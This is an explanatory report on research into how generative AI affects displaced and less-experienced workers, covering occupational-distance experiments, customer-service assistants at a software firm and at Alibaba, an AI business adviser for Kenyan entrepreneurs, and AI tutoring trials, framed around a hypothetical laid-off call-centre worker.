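A displaced worker usually has to change occupations, and how much the new work differs from the old may matter more than her level of education. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested this at IG, a British financial trading firm. Participants planned and then wrote an article for the company's website, a task its web analysts normally do.

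The experiment included 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists, whose work is related to the analysts', and 40 software developers and data scientists, whose work is not (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*). The researchers randomly chose who could use the company's own AI tools. The scores below, on a 1-to-5 scale, come from Rand and from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

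| | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

AI removed the differences between the groups in outlining. With AI, the marketing specialists also wrote as well as the analysts. The technologists, however, scored about 3.4 for their articles whether or not they had AI. The researchers use the term "GenAI wall" for the point past which AI no longer closes the gap between an occupation's members and outsiders.

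In interviews, the technologists said they had treated the articles like technical documentation. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), two of the researchers, write in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* that the technologists often made the AI's drafts worse by cutting them too short for search engines or removing the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing. The marketing specialists had never written such articles either, but they knew what a good one looked like.

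Only 12 analysts took part. If half of them had AI, their score of 3.96 is an average of about six people, so the finding that marketers "matched" them is shaky. The gap between technologists and marketers is based on more people. The technologists' result looks less bleak when speed is considered. Participants took an average of 22 minutes to write with AI and 87 without, so an employer content with a 3.4 article might still be pleased. The experiment also dates from 2024, so its tools were far weaker than today's, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves.

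Data scientists and developers are educated, so a lack of schooling did not hold them back. That could be encouraging for Denise. Her eleven years of insurance calls put her close to claims handling, and closer to a hospital's patient-services desk than many graduates are. Bookkeeping is much further away. If the wall is real, AI will help her most with moves to neighbouring jobs. But those are often office jobs too, which the economic models predict will benefit least from AI. AI may therefore help her least with the moves that would take her furthest from automation.

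### When the user has to judge the answer

AI nearly closed the gap in Argentina but not for the technologists at IG. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials that also reviews earlier experiments, offers the better of two explanations. AI has tended to level performance when the tool supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, as in some customer-service rollouts, or when its output was reliably good. Gaps have tended to widen when users had to decide for themselves which advice to accept. For example, when Kenyan entrepreneurs received open-ended business advice from AI, the stronger ones gained and the weaker ones lost. The other explanation, from Candelon and Bojinov, is that AI helps outsiders to plan more than to carry out a plan. That doesn't fit the Argentine task, in which people had to write the finished reply.

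In Argentina, a participant could paste the assistant's reply without judging it and still score well. The technologists had to judge a draft, and did so poorly. Anand and Idan's students had to decide what to ask and whether to believe the answers, though the concept map left them fewer of those decisions to make.

This suggests designing tools for displaced workers so that someone with expertise has already made the hard choices. For example, a claims tool could give Denise a list of the checks that experienced handlers make instead of an empty chat box. Candelon and Bojinov would also train users in the basics of the field, so that they can recognise a good result, and would put this ahead of training in AI. Anand and Idan instead recommend short training in using AI. None of the experiments compared the two kinds of training, so they don't settle the disagreement.

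But a reliable assistant could also replace the worker it helps. About 64% of the Argentine participants who used the assistant pasted its text in full. If a model can write the reply that well, an employer could send it the email directly instead of hiring someone. AI may open a job to newcomers only while it is good enough to help a novice but not good enough to work alone, and more capable models could shorten that period. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) reaches a related conclusion by modeling workers who either do a task themselves or delegate it to a machine. In many of the cases it studies, inequality falls as the technology improves and then rises. For example, inequality could fall at first because only the weakest workers gain by delegating. It could then rise once everyone delegates, because pay would depend on the remaining tasks, at which some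 people are much better than others.

### What a short assigned task cannot measure

Because these experiments assigned people at random, they are good evidence that AI changed what people could do in the minutes or days they were observed, but much weaker evidence about jobs. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that the experiments keep the task fixed and give the worker a tool, so they can't measure whether an employer would cut the position or never advertise it. Junior and senior staff also do different work in real firms, and much of what juniors do is the text-based work that AI handles best. An experiment that gives both the same task misses this difference.

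None of the participants applied for a job, and Denise would still have to prove her skill to a recruiter. Recruiters in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) did favour candidates who listed AI skills, including self-taught ones. But Lombardi, who co-wrote the Argentine study, notes in *AI can equalize not eliminate fundamental abilities* (2026) that AI may be reducing the entry-level hiring through which less educated people usually get started.

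Better scores don't translate directly into pay either. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied contracts on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the work most exposed to AI, clients began to choose workers less on skills and experience and more on price. That might help someone without a degree win a contract, but probably a lower-paid one. In Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out any average effect on earnings above 2% two years after chatbots arrived, even among workers who reported large benefits from them.

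The experiments also show little about people who would not choose to use AI. Cruces and colleagues put the assistant on the same screen as the task, taught people to use it and paid for good answers, yet 16% of those offered it didn't use it. Ordinary workplaces don't arrange all this, and more educated people already use AI more. The less educated participants were probably more at ease with technology than most people with the same schooling, since they had signed up for online surveys, owned or could borrow a computer, and finished a demanding task. About two-thirds had used AI before. Among Anand and Idan's students, preferring to study with language models was only weakly correlated with skill in using them (0.26).

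Finally, almost four in five of the less educated participants in Argentina had jobs. They spent about 10 minutes on a task with little at stake. A person who has just lost her income and must choose and learn a new occupation might use the same tool differently.

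## Field experiments inside firms

A ten-minute task can't show whether people learn from an AI tool over several months, or whether customers notice a difference. Several companies have let economists study their staff before and after they got such a tool. Much of this research is about customer service, the work Denise used to do, because companies record the conversations and can count how many problems each agent solves.

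### How a customer-service assistant works

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), examines a large American software company whose agents answer technical questions from small businesses in typed chats averaging about 40 minutes. An AI assistant that only the agent can see suggests replies and links to the company's technical documents. The agent can send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

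The assistant's developer further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on past chats labelled with their results, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. Chats by top performers counted for more, so the model could learn habits that good agents might struggle to explain, such as asking more questions before proposing a fix. The developer also trained it to favor sympathetic replies and avoid unprofessional ones. The model makes no suggestion when its training data has too few examples of a problem.

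### The rollout to 5,172 agents

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because its budget was limited and only two trainers ran the three-hour introductory sessions. Agents on the same team therefore got access at different times, so the economists could compare each agent's change in performance with the change over the same months among agents who didn't yet have the tool. The data cover 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, and 1,636 of them used the assistant.

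Managers chose which agents went first, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. If they favoured agents who were about to improve anyway, the estimate is too high. The company also ran a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, and the results were similar. But the economists had no data on the pilot's control group, so they compared the agents randomly chosen for treatment with everyone else.

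With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour, about 2.3 instead of 2. The weakest fifth of agents, ranked by speed, success rate and customer satisfaction, solved 36% more. The strongest fifth did not clearly solve more, and their success rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Summaries that report gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices use figures from the 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

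After two months with the assistant, new agents did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who lacked it. Weaker agents' messages became more like those of strong agents after the rollout, which is consistent with the tool passing on the strong agents' methods. The time saved was greatest for moderately rare problems, at about 14%, compared with 10% for the most common. Most agents already know how to handle common problems such as password resets, and the model has too few examples of the rarest problems to help much with them.

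Customers also wrote in a friendlier tone, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25%. Among agents with less than six months' experience, the share who quit each month fell from 25% to about 15%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are less confident in this last result because the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

### When the assistant went down

The assistant sometimes went down for minutes or hours, once because an engineer's test crashed it. These outages show how well agents could work without it. If agents had only been passing on its suggestions, they should have slowed to their old speed during the outages.

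Customer support agents who had used an AI assistant still finished chats 15 to 25% faster during outages than before they first got it. They were only a little faster in an outage one month after getting access but considerably faster in one after three months, which suggests that they were learning. The gain appeared only among agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely in their first month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that trying unfamiliar replies let these agents see how customers reacted.

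This is more encouraging than the task experiments, in which some people did worse once the AI was gone. Agents who handle similar problems for months and see a customer's reaction to every reply probably learn more than people who spend ten minutes with a chatbot. But the outage figures are noisy, and they measure only speed because the economists couldn't tell which of these chats succeeded. The gain during outages was also at least as large as the 10 to 15% gain when the tool was working, and it is hard to see why losing the assistant would make anyone faster. Perhaps the chats during outages were simpler. The agents who followed suggestions may also have been keener learners to begin with.

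### Alibaba's randomised trial

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a much larger randomised experiment on its shopping platform Taobao in early 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 5,940 customer-service agents who had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, mostly near the start of the chat. Customers asked about refunds, returns and late deliveries, and agents typically handled two or three chats at a time.

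The offer had a modest effect. Agents with access identified the problem 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster, and their average customer rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. The assistant did not change Alibaba's rules on what an agent may do about a late parcel.

Agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats, and 18% of those with access never used one, so the estimated effect of use is larger than the effect of access. If access led an agent to go from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them, the agent would identify the problem in 27.6% less time, chats would be 4.1% shorter and ratings would rise by 0.18 points. This calculation assumes that access doesn't affect agents who never use the suggestions, and Ni and colleagues detected no such effect.

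The average hides large differences between agents. Ni and colleagues sorted them into fifths by the ratings they had received before the experiment.

| Agents by earlier rating | Time to identify the problem: effect of the offer | Time to identify the problem: effect of use | Customer rating: effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | −6.4% | −15.5% | +0.81 |
| Second | −10.4% | −30.4% | +0.19 |
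| Middle | −10.9% | −37.0% | +0.08 |
| Fourth | −7.1% | −31.5% | no clear change |
| Strongest fifth | −3.9% | −16.7% | −0.28 |

The weakest fifth of agents used the assistant in 39.3% of chats and the strongest fifth in 18.3%, although the company had put the same tool on everyone's screen. This difference in use accounts for only part of the difference in results, because the estimated effect of use on ratings also differs, at +2.14 points for the weakest fifth and −1.51 for the strongest. Multiplying each figure by the group's rate of use gives about +0.84 and −0.28, close to the effects of being offered the assistant. Both estimates of the effect of use are extrapolations, since few agents used the assistant in every chat.

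The gain for the weakest fifth may also be overstated. Ratings are partly luck, so agents who score very badly one month tend to do better the next, with or without AI. Comparing them with equally weak agents who lacked the tool should remove this rebound. But the weakest agents' average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98 after they got the assistant, and the estimated effect is almost exactly as large as that rise. This implies that similar agents without the tool hardly recovered, which would be surprising. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because the American study found the same ranking of gains and its economists found little sign of such a rebound when they looked for it.

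Ni and colleagues think the assistant made good agents worse by disrupting how they handled several chats at once. Using it increased the time the strongest fifth of agents spent away from a given chat by about 27%, and they spent half of these absences on the opening stage of another customer's chat. Replies in the later stages slowed by 17 to 19%, and more customers came back within ten minutes. Quicker openings plausibly encouraged good agents to start on the next customer and leave the first one waiting.

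Ni and colleagues considered four other explanations, but found little evidence that the strongest agents got less accurate diagnoses, relied on them more, took longer to consider them or had more chats at once. Some of the evidence for disruption only just meets the loosest commonly used threshold for statistical significance, and they call it consistent with their account, not proof of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect a simpler cause, that good agents accept adequate suggestions instead of writing better replies themselves. The strongest fifth of agents at Alibaba still had much higher ratings than the weakest fifth, at 3.85 against 2.98.

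### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Small-business owners who ask an AI how to make more money face a much harder choice than customer-service agents choosing between a few replies to a specific question. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested an AI adviser with 640 people running small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. A random half could send questions over WhatsApp to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered each one with three to five suggestions suited to a business with little money. The others received links to standard business training guides, which almost nobody used.

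Over the next two months, the researchers asked everyone four times about their revenue and profits, and detected no average effect. According to the published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser made businesses that started below the median do nearly 10% worse, and may have made those above it do over 15% better. The gain is less certain than the loss and could still be due to chance.

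Otis and colleagues compared the questions and answers of the stronger and weaker owners and found nothing that could explain the difference, although *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, attributes it partly to the stronger owners' more precise questions. The two groups did act on different advice. The weaker owners were especially likely to cut prices or spend more on advertising. The stronger ones picked changes that suited their business, such as stocking a car-wash detergent that customers wanted or finding another source of power during blackouts.

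One of the weaker owners, who sold milk, raised prices after the supplier did, lost some customers and asked the adviser what to do. The suggestions Otis and colleagues reproduce include explaining the increase to customers, selling smaller quantities, and occasionally offering two for the price of one. The adviser listed the two-for-one offer as confidently as the free step of explaining the increase, though the offer could wipe out the margin of a seller whose costs have just risen.

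Otis and colleagues argue that suggested replies leave much less to the user's judgement. Judgement is also where the technologists at IG struggled. Business owners get slower feedback too. An agent sees within a minute whether a reply calmed the customer, but it can take an owner weeks to find out that a price cut lost money, and by then other things have changed.

More than half the owners in the Kenya trial had finished college, so "weaker" did not mean uneducated. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for only a year. The trial is still a warning for displaced workers who try self-employment. If Denise started a bookkeeping business, she would also be new to running one, and she would have to sort a general chatbot's good advice from its bad.

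### When the AI answers the customer itself

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI system that talks to customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 human agents, 302 of whom were randomly chosen to supervise the system while it dealt with simple, standard problems. They took over when it failed and handled all other chats themselves. The standard problems made up only about 6% of all chats.

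Chats about standard problems became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower. Ratings for the other chats rose slightly, by 0.09 points, apparently because agents could give them more attention.

The system handled about 11,000 chats, 35% of them without human help. Customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower than similar ones handled by people, but were no more likely to contact the company again about the same problem. The comparison uses matched chats, not random assignment, and the system probably finished the easiest ones alone. Still, it suggests that for simple problems a company could save more than half the time and mainly lose some customer goodwill. A company under pressure to cut costs might well accept that, particularly as AI systems have improved a great deal since 2024.

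Human agents were most useful when they stepped in early. If the AI simply couldn't solve a problem, the agent who took over got ratings about as good as if a person had handled the whole chat. If the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower and agents put in less effort, sending fewer messages and proposing fewer solutions. A job that consisted only of supervising the AI would include many of these chats. Wang and colleagues warn that such a job could exhaust agents emotionally, and that they might gradually lose the skills they need to step in.

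### Pay, hiring and the people missing from the data

All the customer-service studies follow people who had a job, so they usually leave out displaced workers. Like the task experiments, they miss the positions that an employer cuts or never advertises. As Lichtinger points out, they also miss people who could enter an occupation for the first time because of AI.

None of these studies measures agents' pay, staff numbers or hiring after the rollout, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on any of the three. Managers told them that bonuses, which the managers put at 20 to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, may have risen because agents were hitting more targets. But companies commonly raise targets when too many agents hit them, so any increase may not have lasted. At Alibaba, agents earned a fee per chat, and during the supervision trial they still earned it when the AI resolved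 a chat by itself. That rule shared some of the gain with workers, but the company could change it at any time.

The Kenyan trial is the exception, because an owner's profit is nearly the same as her pay. It is also the trial in which the weaker participants ended up worse off.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the software company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. That is equivalent to 120 jobs in a contact centre with 1,000 agents. By industry estimates, about 60% of such agents leave each year, or 50 a month in this example, so the centre could cut the 120 jobs in under two and a half months by not replacing those who left. It would not have to dismiss anyone, so surveys of displaced workers would not count the lost jobs, but 120 people like Denise would not find a vacancy there. If the assistant also leads more new agents to stay, later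 vacancies will become rarer too.

The number of jobs would hold steady if customers asked for help with about 15% more problems. That could happen, since long waits and poor service discourage people from asking, but no study here tests it. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found a less hopeful sign, which is that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that did not.

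### Who profits from the best agents' knowledge

The American assistant works partly because its training data included good agents' chats. Those agents unintentionally taught a system that now helps their colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that this makes top performers more valuable to the company. But bonuses reward an agent's own results, such as chats per hour, so an agent whose way of calming an angry customer helps a thousand colleagues earns nothing extra for it.

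Expert agents may even lose out when their recorded conversations help train the assistant, since narrowing the gap between agents can lower an expert's pay. What the model learned from them also stays in the software after they resign. Only the company and its software supplier can use the recordings, whoever legally owns them. The three economists suggest that firms may need to pay people for contributing to a model's training, because the next version will have less to learn from if top agents stop inventing better replies. Top agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their work.

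Some contact centres have begun to treat improving the AI's suggestions as a job in itself. One manager told the economists that skilled agents there now review the suggestions and write better ones. This gives experts new work, but a centre would need far fewer people for it than for answering customers.

### Replacing an expert, and being replaced

These trials are good news, at least at first, for someone hired to do work that used to take an experienced agent. She would be useful within weeks, face fewer angry customers, and probably learn something she could still use when the assistant failed. But the next novice could do the same, so she couldn't expect an expert's wage. The outage results also come from agents answering questions about one company's products, and nobody has tested how much of that learning would carry over to another employer.

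Denise would not be that person in customer service, because she isn't a novice there. Her eleven years of taking calls are her strongest qualification, but the American assistant did not clearly increase the output of agents with more than a year's experience. If she applied to another contact centre, she would compete with beginners who, with an AI assistant, could perform after two months like agents with six months' experience. Expertise-levelling would help her only in an occupation that was new to her, such as claims handling, and only if the employer was hiring.

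A laid-off worker loses access to the AI assistant on her last day, along with the colleagues and customers who helped her learn. If her employer trained its AI on recorded calls, her best calls may have helped train the system that replaced her. She can still use a general chatbot, but it is more like the Kenyan adviser than the contact-centre assistant, because nobody has already selected the answers that work.

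## Trials of AI tutoring

A displaced worker could study bookkeeping with an ordinary chatbot, but if she pasted in a practice question, the chatbot would simply answer it, and she might learn very little. Developers of AI tutors try to prevent this by limiting how the software responds. Almost all trials of these tutors have taken place in schools, so they are better evidence about learning with AI than about displaced workers.

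### Hints instead of answers

Tutoring software is much older than chatbots. *Piloting Intelligent Tutoring Systems to Enhance Sectoral Training Programs* (Cade, Amin and colleagues, 2023) describes an intelligent tutoring system as software that tracks what learners do, uses this to estimate what they know, and adapts the lesson to them. Earlier systems displayed hints that people had written in advance. A language model can respond to whatever learners type, but it can also do the exercise for them, so developers usually instruct AI tutors to give hints rather than answers. Some tutors also step in after a mistake, or require mastery practice, in which learners must solve several problems in a row before moving on.

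Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online-learning non-profit Khan Academy, mainly gives hints. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) paraphrases an exchange with a pupil who had entered 48 as the area of a triangle. Khanmigo asked how the pupil got that, and the pupil typed "6 x 8". Khanmigo replied that this was the area of a rectangle and asked what to do next for a triangle. A plain chatbot would probably have halved 48 and explained the formula, so the pupil would have had the right answer sooner but wouldn't have had to work out the missing step.

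The argument for such guardrails draws heavily on a trial in Turkish high schools by Bastani and colleagues (2025). Some pupils practised maths with unrestricted access to GPT-4, while others used a version that gave hints designed by teachers. According to Oreopoulos and Low, pupils with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams taken without AI. The version with hints avoided this harm, but that only put pupils level with classmates who had no AI.

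A plain chatbot does not always hurt learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On tests taken without AI, students randomly chosen to have access to ChatGPT or other AI tools scored 0.28 SD higher than the others straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later.

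The chat logs showed that 61% of the AI users worked with the chatbot, mainly by asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work for them. The essays of those who had it do the work got better marks at first, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. This fits the Turkish result, but that group was only about seven people, and they chose to use AI that way.

The setting probably helped the undergraduates too, because proctors were watching, a test was coming, and the students' payment depended on how well they did. Students with AI spent about as long on the task as the others. They spent less time writing and used some of the time saved to read and search. Someone studying alone at home could stop once the chatbot had finished the exercise.

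### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

In late 2025, Google tested Guided Learning, a mode of its Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions, with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone (Google, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Researchers randomly chose half the classes in each school and year group to use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device. Their teacher introduced the topic, prepared questions to start the conversation with Gemini, and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers of the other classes received the same training but taught as usual.

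Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher on tests set by an outside firm, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists a balanced panel of 1,423 pupils, so about a fifth of those enrolled seem to have missed at least one of the two tests.

About 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes used it for at least 12 hours, and Google estimates that doing so raised their scores by 0.38 SD. That estimate appears to attribute the whole improvement to these pupils, as if those with 11 hours had gained nothing. Google's other estimate, 0.016 SD per hour of use, implies a gain of about 0.19 SD for 12 hours and is probably more accurate.

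The pupils used Gemini much as Google hoped. About 97% of messages were on topic, and pupils mainly sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations. But Google did not test Gemini separately from the lessons built around it, so much of the gain may have come from the teachers, the pair work and the novelty of the devices. Google describes the teachers' role as no less essential than Gemini's.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

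Oreopoulos and Low studied a much longer deployment, over two school years from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They randomly chose one or two of the three year groups in each school. Pupils in those year groups who were behind in maths spent their daily 25-to-40-minute remedial session on Khan Academy exercises and could open the Khanmigo chatbot with one click. The other year groups kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included practice software without a chatbot.

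Maths scores rose by about 0.06 SD per school year in the chosen year groups. The first year's gain was too small to distinguish from zero, and the estimate for the second year was 0.08 SD. These are effects of offering the remedial sessions, so they include pupils who had already left, often because their scores had improved. For pupils who took part throughout the second year, the estimate is 0.14 SD. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy and had no role in the study, prefers to focus on this larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*.

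Neither figure isolates what the AI added, because pupils with Khanmigo also did far more Khan Academy exercises than the others. Those who took part in the second year practised for about 18 hours. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo estimated that an hour of practice raises scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classes that used the time best. At those rates, 18 hours would raise scores by roughly 0.08 to 0.15 SD without AI. The pupils with Khanmigo gained 0.14 SD, so practice alone could explain the whole gain. The comparison is rough, since nobody randomly assigned pupils to do the same exercises with or without the AI, and Khanmigo may have made a modest contribution that the trial was too imprecise to detect.

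Pupils did not message Khanmigo much. In the second year, 96% messaged it at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of practice days and in 17% of exercise sessions that included a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages by type.

| Kind of message | Share | Paraphrased example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "10, 6" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
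| Mathematical question or reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal effort | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

The large share of bare answers may show that pupils weren't thinking, but a tutor that keeps asking short questions will also get short answers. The messages asking for the solution are easier to interpret. One pupil wrote, "just give me it I already got it wrong". Hints don't help a pupil who sees no point in doing the problem again and wants to be finished with it.

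In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself during exercises, but pupils used it no more than before. Khan Academy has since redesigned the exercises so that Khanmigo is active throughout, too late for the trial. The programme is still good value at about $15 per pupil per year, even if it mostly provides supervised practice.

### Getting learners to use a tutor

Many pupils don't log in to their AI tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor, with 174 young children in one US school district and 181 in another. All the children were supposed to have two half-hour sessions a week. Some worked alone, while others sat in small groups with a human helper who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle-school pupils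 in the other.

Among the children without a helper, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the software. Average use, counting these children, was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, while the developer recommends at least 30. Helpers increased the average by one minute a week in the first district and 4.4 in the second, even though they spent up to half of each session on conversation. Children with helpers read 71% to 80% more stories, but they still read very little, and their reading scores did not improve. Helpers also did not clearly raise the share of children who ever logged in.

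In these three school trials, pupils' use of the software was more closely linked to the timetable than to the software's quality. In Sierra Leone, a teacher ran the session and the whole class used Gemini. In Tennessee, the daily session got pupils to do the exercises, but talking to Khanmigo was optional. In Robinson and colleagues' districts, schools had officially scheduled time for the tutor, but in most weeks most children didn't use it.

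Software can also make help harder to avoid. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested this in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County who used a maths practice program called NUMI. They randomly varied whether pupils had an AI tutor and whether they had to practise to mastery. The idea behind combining the two is that a pupil who can skip ahead after a mistake has little reason to learn from it. After some mistakes, the AI tutor walked the pupil through the solution, asking short questions along the way. Pupils without the tutor saw a worked solution, which is easy to skim, as the education think tank FutureEd points out.

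After a mistake, pupils with the AI tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover. They also worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. Mastery practice led more pupils to solve three problems in a row, but on its own did not raise scores on a test a week later. Pupils who had both the AI and mastery practice did better on the material they had practised, though the gain was only marginally significant. This trial gives better evidence about the AI itself than the Khanmigo trial does, because the researchers assigned the AI separately from the exercises.

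### AI that assists the tutor

Another approach is to give the AI to a human tutor. Tutor CoPilot reads the chat between a tutor and a pupil and suggests what the tutor might say next, such as a simpler question or a similar problem. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, summarises a two-month test from 2024 in *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*. Researchers randomly gave the tool to 388 of 783 online maths tutors, who taught 1,013 pupils from mostly poor families in a southern US school district.

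Pupils passed the short quiz at the end of a lesson 66% of the time when their tutor had the AI tool and 62% of the time when they did not. Among pupils of low-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. Weaker tutors with the tool did about as well as stronger tutors without it. The tool cost roughly $20 per tutor per year. The trial was not designed to detect effects on state exams, so it is unclear whether the higher pass rate reflects lasting knowledge.

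Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, had a larger role in a trial in five British secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, covers 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or a chat, so pupils didn't have to ask for help. Some chats were with a human tutor. In the others, LearnLM drafted each message and a human tutor approved or changed it.

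Pupils who had chatted with the supervised AI got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. The difference between the AI and the human tutors could be due to chance, but the AI's advantage over the hints almost certainly was not. Tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with at most a couple of characters changed, and found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. They most often stepped in because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience, so a person seems to be better at noticing when to stop.

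Both tools could help with the shortage of instructors that can delay retraining when many people lose their jobs at once. When asked what was most useful about LearnLM, 82% of the supervising tutors chose being able to help several pupils at the same time. Tutor CoPilot might let a training provider hire less experienced instructors, perhaps even someone like Denise, who is used to explaining things patiently to strangers. However, the tutors in the trial already had almost two years' experience on average.

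### Prior skill

Google found that pupils who were already good at maths gained most from Gemini. The effect was 0.195 standard deviations (SD) larger for each SD a pupil started above average. By that estimate, a pupil who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Google suspects that lower motivation, weaker reading and less familiarity with computers held the weaker pupils back.

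Robinson and colleagues saw a similar difference in who used the tutor at all. Among the children without a helper, those who logged in tended to be better readers and were less likely to receive special education. Oreopoulos and Low detected no difference by starting level in Tennessee, but all their pupils were behind in maths and the trial could rule out only large differences.

In contrast, Tutor CoPilot helped the weaker tutors' pupils most. This is probably because a tutor, like a customer-service agent, can pass on a good suggestion without fully understanding why it is good. A pupil has to work on the problem to benefit from a hint, which is easier for someone who already knows most of what the problem requires. If so, AI that does part of a task will often narrow gaps, while AI that teaches may widen them unless its lessons are designed around the people furthest behind. This could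 also help explain why AI assistants look more equalising in short experiments than in records of workers over several years.

Prior skill also depends on the subject. Denise might learn claims handling faster than bookkeeping, where she would be closer to the weaker pupils in Sierra Leone. Like them, she would probably need a tutor that began with the basics she lacked, even if the course assumed she knew them.

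### Willing learners

Trials with more motivated learners tend to find larger gains, but they also have weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI tutor for science GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils offered Medly scored 0.33 SD higher than those who revised as usual. But 31% of the 929 pupils who took the first test did not take the last one, and more of these pupils were in the comparison group, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

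The closest comparison between AI and human tutors for adults involves prospective graduate students. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned students to an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor on a video call, or an hour of unrelated videos. Before and after, the students answered questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for many US graduate schools. Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. Students with a human tutor gained about as much. The evidence that AI and human tutoring are equivalent is firm for maths but not for the verbal questions, on which students with human tutors gained slightly more.

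The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents per session, while the researchers assume $75 an hour for a human. The AI tutors had little special software around them, so the results depended more on the models than on careful design. The students took the second test straight after the hour, so it is unclear how much they remembered a week later. The researchers, at the student-jobs company Handshake, invited about 70,000 students, mostly aged 18 to 23, and analysed results for 2,383. This group was unusual, because someone who signs up for an hour of maths tuition and finishes two tests is far more likely to talk to the tutor than a 12-year-old in a remedial lesson.

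A displaced adult may be somewhere in between. She has a stronger reason to study than a schoolchild, and if she is unemployed she has some free time. But the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit, lists transport, child care, training costs and the need to keep earning among the barriers facing workers without degrees. She may also be choosing a subject for the first time in decades, with nobody to tell her whether it will lead to a job.

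### The Per Scholas trial

The best evidence on adults preparing for new work comes from Per Scholas, a non-profit that offers free technology training to people the industry has tended to exclude. With AIR and the University of Memphis, it built an intelligent tutoring system for its IT support course, which prepares people for the exam for CompTIA A+, a standard certificate in that field. The system is more like older tutoring software than a chatbot. It simulates the problems support technicians deal with, tracks what the learner has mastered, and gives hints and feedback. "They're not giving you the answer, they're pointing you toward the answer," one instructor told Cade's team during the pilot.

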